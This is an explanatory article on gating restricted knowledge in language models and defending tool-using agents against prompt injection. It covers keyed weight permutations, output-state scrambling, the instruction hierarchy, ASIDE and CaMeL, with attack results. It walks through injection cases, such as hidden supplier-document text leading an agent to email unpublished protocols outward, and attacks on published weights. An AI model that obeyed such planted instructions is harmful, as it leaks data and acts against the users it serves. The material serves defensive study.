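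They also trained the larger model to follow instructions, and another language model judged the answers. The keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, and the public model's fell to about 15%. Since these rates add up to about 100%, the judge was probably comparing the two models with each other. If so, the public model's lower rate doesn't mean its answers got worse.

The third test comes closest to restricting access to particular facts. The researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the smaller model on their biographies. They then gave it three of a person's details and asked for the fourth. The keyed model recalled every fact they tested, and the public model recalled none.

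The researchers counted an answer only if the model's most probable continuation matched exactly. The probability that the public model gives to the right salary could therefore have risen without that salary ever ranking first. Probes like those of Vanagas and colleagues could be used to look for such traces, but the researchers report no such probes.

To restrict virology, a developer would have to filter it out of the public text, because otherwise both arrangements would learn it in the first stage.

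A model can have several keys. The researchers trained a 180-million-parameter model with three, for German, Turkish and Spanish. Each level of access included the ones below it, so a user with the Spanish key also got German and Turkish. The researchers did not train the model to work with the keys used separately. Cumulative access suits an organisation with ranked clearances, but not a laboratory that should have access to virology without cybersecurity.

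### Attacks on the published weights

Anyone who downloads the model has all its weights, so the main tests gave the attacker those weights but not the full key.

In one test, the attacker knew half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public model on them. The model learned that half perfectly but recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Two models that had not previously been trained on any biographies had the same results, so the hidden knowledge gave the attacker no advantage. Password locks, by contrast, often fail after fine-tuning on a few examples.

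The biographies may have been an easy case, though, because Deeb and Roger found that recently taught facts are easier to hide than facts from pretraining.

Another test simulated an attacker who had part of the key by applying random subsets of the correct swaps, with 100 subsets for each fraction of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. If an attacker had 90% of an 880-swap key, the 88 missing swaps would still leave 176 components in the wrong place.

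However, recall could stay at zero while some other measure gradually improved. If an attacker could use that measure to tell that a partial key was getting closer to the correct one, the restriction would be much weaker, as with SudoLM's key.

Finally, the researchers tested whether an attacker could use the size of the weights to identify the components that the key moves. They told the attacker how many to look for, and it selected exactly that number, so its best F1 score of about 54% means that about 54% of its choices were correct. This is much better than chance, but the attacker would still have to work out which components swap with which.

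The number of possible keys with *k* swaps among *N* components is at most

*N*! ÷ [(*N* − 2*k*)! × 2ᵏ × *k*!]

There are about 10¹¹⁷ ways to choose 25 swaps among 1,000 neurons. If the attacker knew which 50 neurons moved, about 6 × 10³¹ pairings would remain. An attacker could not try them all, but might not have to. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied secret shuffling of a model's stored intermediate data and found that the number of permutations, even when huge, does not by itself measure security.

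*Tiered Language Models* offers no cryptographic proof. It also lists attacks it does not test, including a structured search for the permutation, analysis of the model's internal states, and combinations of methods.

A proof that detecting a hidden task is hard in the worst case would not settle the matter either. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) used a permutation key to hide one image classifier inside another. It proved that deciding whether any permutation of a given network would perform a hidden task well enough is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But a trained network that carries traces of its key may be an easier case.

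Guo and colleagues also suggest generating the permutation from a short password, scrambled first so that a single wrong character gives an unrelated permutation. A Tiered Language Model's key is the list of swaps itself, so a key with only a few errors still produces nearly the right arrangement.

### What a prompt can reach

A prompt can't supply the key, because software rearranges the weights before the model processes any text. If the anonymous user typed the entire list of swaps, the model would process it as more tokens, which would affect the numbers passing through the network but could not move a neuron from one layer to another. On a hosted service, the provider's server could apply the key only for the laboratory's account, making the key an external gate.

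The guarantee is still weaker than for a deleted module, because a deleted module's weights cannot affect the public model's output. In the toy network, changing neuron A to improve the keyed result also changed the public result. Private training can therefore leave information in weights that the public model uses, and a prompt might draw some of it out. The experiments suggest that little information leaks, but leakage remains mathematically possible. The researchers argue that their design should be less vulnerable to prompt-based attacks than a password, but they did not test jailbreaks.

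A leaked key is harder to contain when the model's weights are published. The provider of a hosted model can close accounts and replace the model, but the developer of a published model can't withdraw the copies people already have. Everyone with a copy can use the leaked key, as well as any better attack that somebody discovers years later.

### Scrambling the model's last internal state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) rearranges the model's internal state and leaves the weights in place. The output layer turns the final state into a score for each possible token. Just before that layer, software shuffles the state's numbers, flips some of their signs and applies three reflections. With the correct key, the software reverses these operations exactly.

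Suppose the final state is (5, 2), and the output layer uses the first number as the score for "virus" and the second as the score for "cell", so the model would choose "virus". If the software swaps the numbers and then flips the sign of the first, the state becomes (−2, 5) and the model chooses "cell". Reversing both steps restores (5, 2). The server uses a secret that it keeps to create a new scramble for each request, which makes it harder to learn a fixed pattern.

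Adding a key to the model's internal state may not be enough to restrict access, because the network can learn to ignore the key. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) calls this key absorption. In one test, an image classifier was right 90.4% of the time with a valid key and 90.1% with an invalid one.

K-OTG also trains an adapter on two versions of each example. With the key, the model learns to give the answer, and without it, the model learns to produce a marker meaning that access is blocked. The user can show authorisation in either of two ways:

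- *From the service*: the server supplies the user's role, which can be general, coding or mathematics. The prompt can't change it. Khan recommends this version.
- *As text*: the user puts a key in the prompt, and ordinary software looks for an exact match. Persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker, but anyone who obtains the key can type it.

In the deployed version, the server answers unauthorised requests with the block marker and doesn't run the model, so a jailbreak from the anonymous user never reaches it. But this protection comes from checking the credential first, which a service could do without any scrambling.

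Blocking every request is also too strict for a provider that wants to answer the anonymous user's ordinary questions. The provider could give everyone the general role, but the restriction would then depend on how well K-OTG keeps the roles apart. In tests on two models with about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the right key unlocked its role for at least 91% of prompts. A wrong key unlocked the role for up to 10%, which would be a serious leak if the role were virology.

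The other tests used only about 20 examples per task. With the correct key, the larger model scored 66.7% on mathematics problems, compared with 94.4% for the original model, though so few problems give only a rough estimate. Without a key, both models scored zero on mathematics and summarising. Changing the scramble five times left the authorised answers to six prompts identical, so the software was reversing the scramble correctly. The scrambling slowed the models by about 40%, but Khan thinks better-optimised software could reduce this.

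Khan did no dedicated red-teaming and claims that K-OTG provides practical access control but not cryptographic secrecy. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling software. Someone who stole the model and its adapter could run them without that software, so K-OTG is better suited to a hosted service than to a published model.

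## What stops manipulated text from triggering a privileged action?

A secret key or a switched-off module limits what a model can work out. Many services also let a model act for the user by reading files, sending email or making payments, and these actions need a different kind of control. The model only writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software runs the tool.

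A model with every restricted module switched off can still write a tool call for a payment, because doing so takes no restricted knowledge. The software that carries out the call can refuse it regardless of what the model writes, so that software should decide which actions are permitted.

### A valid credential and somebody else's request

Suppose a virologist at the laboratory logs in and asks the model to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary to the head of the laboratory. The server checks her credential and switches on the virology module. But the document contains hidden instructions telling the model to send the laboratory's unpublished protocols to an outside address. The model follows them and writes two extra tool calls, one to read the protocols and one to email them. The software runs both because the virologist's account has permission to read those files and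 send email.

The gate correctly opened for an authorized user with a valid credential, but the request came from whoever wrote the hidden text. The open gate makes the attack more useful to the attacker, because the hidden instructions can also request any knowledge in the virology module.

Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. A deputy is a program that acts for others using its own permissions, and it is confused when somebody gets it to use those permissions for the wrong purpose. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the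 billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, but they could not give it one for the billing file because they did not have one.

Least privilege limits the damage in the laboratory's case. If the session can't read the protocols while it is summarising a supplier's document, an attacker can't use the document's hidden instructions to obtain them. But the session needs some permissions to do its job, and an attacker can misuse those through hidden text.

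### Training a model to rank its instructions

One response is to teach the model whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction with full system privileges. They gave the developer's system message the highest priority, the user's message a lower one, and material from tools, such as web pages, the lowest.

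The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. When a lower-priority instruction was consistent with the higher-priority one, the model learned to follow both. When they conflicted, it usually learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore. They report that the model's defence against system message extraction improved by 63%, and that its robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% although the training included no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

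The hierarchy has since become standard practice. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it as a core mechanism for keeping models controllable and cites the chain of command in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels.

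Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking a mathematical form. OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, tool. Start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that the instructions at level *i* would accept. Then, working down from the top,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

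Suppose the system message allows email only within the laboratory, and the virologist asks the model to send a summary to the laboratory's head. The model can follow both instructions. If the text it is summarizing contains a hidden instruction to email an outside address, the model should ignore it because it conflicts with the system message. But the hidden instruction could instead be to recommend the supplier's most expensive product in the summary. This conflicts with neither the system message nor the virologist's request, so a model that followed the formula literally would comply.

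To train GPT-5-Mini, the researchers wrote simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote conflicting messages, tested them on GPT-5-Mini and revised the ones that failed. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it followed the higher-priority instruction.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
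| Robustness to people adapting their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The second row is the most informative because the attackers could respond to what they saw. Training cut their success rate from about 36% to about 12%. The model also reached the top of OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks.

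Tests of the hierarchy can also leave out the model's choice of tools, which matters most for actions. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), the tool tasks in an earlier benchmark, IHEval, supply the tool calls and their results in advance. A model can do well on those tasks without choosing its own tools in a working system.

Whether 12% is acceptable depends on what the model can do. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) considers even a 1% vulnerability rate too high for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and work systems, and argues for enforcing limits in code. Vardanyan founded a company that makes such an agent, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because an attacker can plant the same text in many documents and needs only one to work.

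### Marking text as data inside the model

The instruction hierarchy relies on markers in the sequence of tokens to show where each message came from. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put this information into the numbers that represent each token. Software outside the model labels every token as instruction or data, according to where it came from. Instruction tokens keep their usual numbers. For data tokens, the software takes the numbers two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

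(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

If the vector for a word in the virologist's request begins with the pair (3, 1), the vector for the same word in the supplier's document begins with (−1, 3). The document's author can't undo this rotation by imitating a marker, because the software doesn't use the text to decide which tokens to rotate.

This comes close to the separate channel that fixed the telephone network, but only for the label, and the model still has to learn what to do with the label. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They compared these models with others trained the same way but with markers and a written explanation of which text was data.

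The main test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scores well if it obeys the instruction in the instruction part but ignores it in the data part. The rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in usefulness for most models.

Attack success rates also fell, but less decisively. On average, the success rate of prompt injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on a set of coding tasks. On two sets from another benchmark, the rates fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%, although the rate for Llama 2 7B rose on one of those sets. When users wrote the attacks themselves, the rotation helped somewhat on two benchmarks, slightly on a third and not at all on a fourth.

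The rotation seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers left the injected text unrotated and changed nothing else, one model followed the instructions in it almost twice as often. In the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, a signal associated with instructions was active on 39% of injected tokens, compared with 15% in the rotated version.

Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on single exchanges, not long sessions with tools. Their attacks came from existing benchmarks, so none was designed to defeat the rotation. ASIDE gives the model a reliable signal of which text is data, but nothing in the model's arithmetic prevents that data from influencing what it does next. Blocking all such influence would stop an agent from summarising documents, because a summary has to depend on the text it summarises.

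### Checking permissions before an action runs

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) describes a way to check a model's tool calls without changing the model. The user's device attaches a list of current permissions to each request, along with a key meant to reveal tampering. The server compares each tool call with the list. If the call exceeds the permissions, the server refuses it or asks the user for further proof of identity.

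Permissions can change from one request to the next. In one of Chan's examples, a user who hasn't entered a password in the last five minutes has only low permissions, so the server refuses to email a stored password and asks for further verification. In another, a user asks for a recipe, and a web page the model reads contains hidden instructions to email a password to a stranger. The server allows the model to read the page but blocks the email. No wording on the page could have changed this, because the server determines permissions without input from the model.

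In Chan's scheme, the device sets the permissions, so an attacker who controls the device might raise them. The server also matches a public key in the request against its own private key. Public keys aren't secret, so a digital signature would be safer, because only the holder of a private key can produce one. Chan illustrates the scheme with scenarios but does not measure how well it works.

The scheme also leaves the confused-deputy problem largely unsolved. Chan acknowledges that it can't stop a harmful action that the current permissions allow. The virologist asked for an email, so her request has to carry permission to send one. The server would then allow the model to email the protocols too, unless the permissions specified the recipient and the contents.

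Other systems tie permissions more closely to the task. Progent writes a least-privilege policy from the user's request and applies it to every later tool call, according to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026). ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if software can trace it to the user, a source the user has authorised or a reliable record.

### Fixing the plan before reading the document

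Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines a fixed plan with a record of where each value came from, and it divides the work between two models. The privileged model writes a short program for the whole task from the user's request, and never sees the contents of untrusted documents. The quarantined model reads those documents but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

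For the virologist's request, the program might have four steps:

1. Read the supplier's document and store its text.
2. Ask the quarantined model to summarise the text.
3. Look up the head of the laboratory in the staff directory.
4. Email the summary to that address.

The hidden instructions reach only the quarantined model. They may spoil the summary, but they can't add a step that reads the protocols, because the privileged model wrote the program before the quarantined model read the document.

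Fixing the steps does not protect the values that pass between them. If step 3 took the address from the supplier's document, an attacker could change the address and the program would send the summary there. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's policies as small functions that inspect these tags before each tool call and return "allow" or "deny". A policy could refuse any email whose recipient came from an untrusted document.

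The tags could also help protect restricted knowledge. If the interpreter marked everything the virology module helped to write as readable only by the laboratory, a policy could stop the model from sending it elsewhere. A provider could switch the module off for the quarantined model when that model only needs to find an address.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state CaMeL's guarantee in two parts:

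- *Control-flow integrity*: the system uses tools only as set out in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information.
- *Policy enforcement*: the system applies the security policy to every tool call.

Untrusted text can still influence which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't trigger an action that the plan doesn't contain. For example, if the plan is to reorder a reagent when the document lists it as discontinued, a false document can trigger the order.

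The guarantee covers attacks hidden in documents, but it does not cover jailbreaks, because CaMeL trusts the user's own request. If the virologist pasted the supplier's document into her message, the privileged model would treat the hidden instructions as hers.

### How well the plan holds, and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination up to three times. Some runs did not finish, and the last column excludes them.

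| Model | CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan alone stopped nearly every attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. The policies blocked the few attacks that remained, but they also nearly halved the number of tasks completed. On this benchmark, the added protection doesn't seem to justify that loss. It might be more worthwhile against an attacker who knew about the fixed plan and concentrated on changing values such as account numbers.

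Two of the successful attacks came from a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model had written a fixed program with a branch for every tool, so instructions in the file could trigger any of them.

Even without policies, CaMeL makes some tasks harder. The privileged model has to plan before it sees any results, so it can't add a step when a document turns out to need one. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial tasks, in which one agent gives work to several others. It lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

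CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence.

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how well models resist prompt injection on their own. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5. They warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance. In a large public competition, adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

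### Where the tracking stops

CaMeL's guarantee holds only where it tracks which data is untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in this tracking when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. The first agent treats the summary of a document as untrusted, but when it includes the summary in a message to the second agent, the second agent treats the whole message as its user's request. In their demonstration, hidden text in a database made the second agent email job applicants' details to an outsider, although both agents were running CaMeL.

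The solution gives each message two slots, one for instructions and one for values. The second agent's privileged model reads the instructions but never the values, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction slot. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the two slots. On the industrial tasks, the change lowered task success by a further 3.2 percentage points.

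Garby and colleagues found smaller leaks in the interpreter. It updates a value's tags only when a step runs, so it can miss a dependency when a secret makes the program skip a step. It also retries failed programs from outside the tracked part of the system, and each retry can reveal a little about why the last attempt failed. The researchers built their own interpreter and used a proof checker to verify that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the plan explicitly allows it. This guarantee still depends on someone labelling the sources correctly.

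### Rules that somebody has to write

An external check can enforce only the rules it has. For payments, Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that software can apply exactly:

send money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source. A strict rule against using tainted values in privileged actions stops a false invoice from redirecting a payment, but it also stops the agent from paying a genuine invoice, because the amount and account number still come from an untrusted document. In the banking tests, three tasks required the agent to act on a file's contents, so it could not complete them under a strict rule.

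Garby and colleagues let the privileged model make exceptions in advance by marking certain untrusted values as acceptable for a particular purpose. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to use the payment details in a file that the attacker had changed. Tracking can show that the details came from the file, but not whether those details are trustworthy.

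The service could ask the user to confirm such payments. *PACE* (2026) notes that one system, RTBAS, does this when its automatic checks can't establish that an action is safe. Confirmation returns the decision to the user, whose permission is at stake, but it helps only if the user reads each request carefully.

Some rules also concern the sequence of events. The laboratory might require its biosafety officer to approve every purchase of a controlled material before it is made. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they don't naturally express rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines the entire program before it runs and sends it back for repair if any route through it breaks such a rule. The check sometimes rejects safe programs because it doesn't calculate exactly how many times a loop will run.

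### Text that goes back to the user

Rules about tool calls cannot establish that an answer is true. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to book a particular hotel. An attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, including the planted recommendation. Its policy allowed this because showing public reviews to the user is part of the agent's job.

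The supplier's document could mislead the virologist in the same way. Under CaMeL, its hidden text can't send the protocols anywhere, but it can add a claim to the summary that the supplier needs them to complete an order. If she believes this and sends them herself, the software will allow it because the request is hers.
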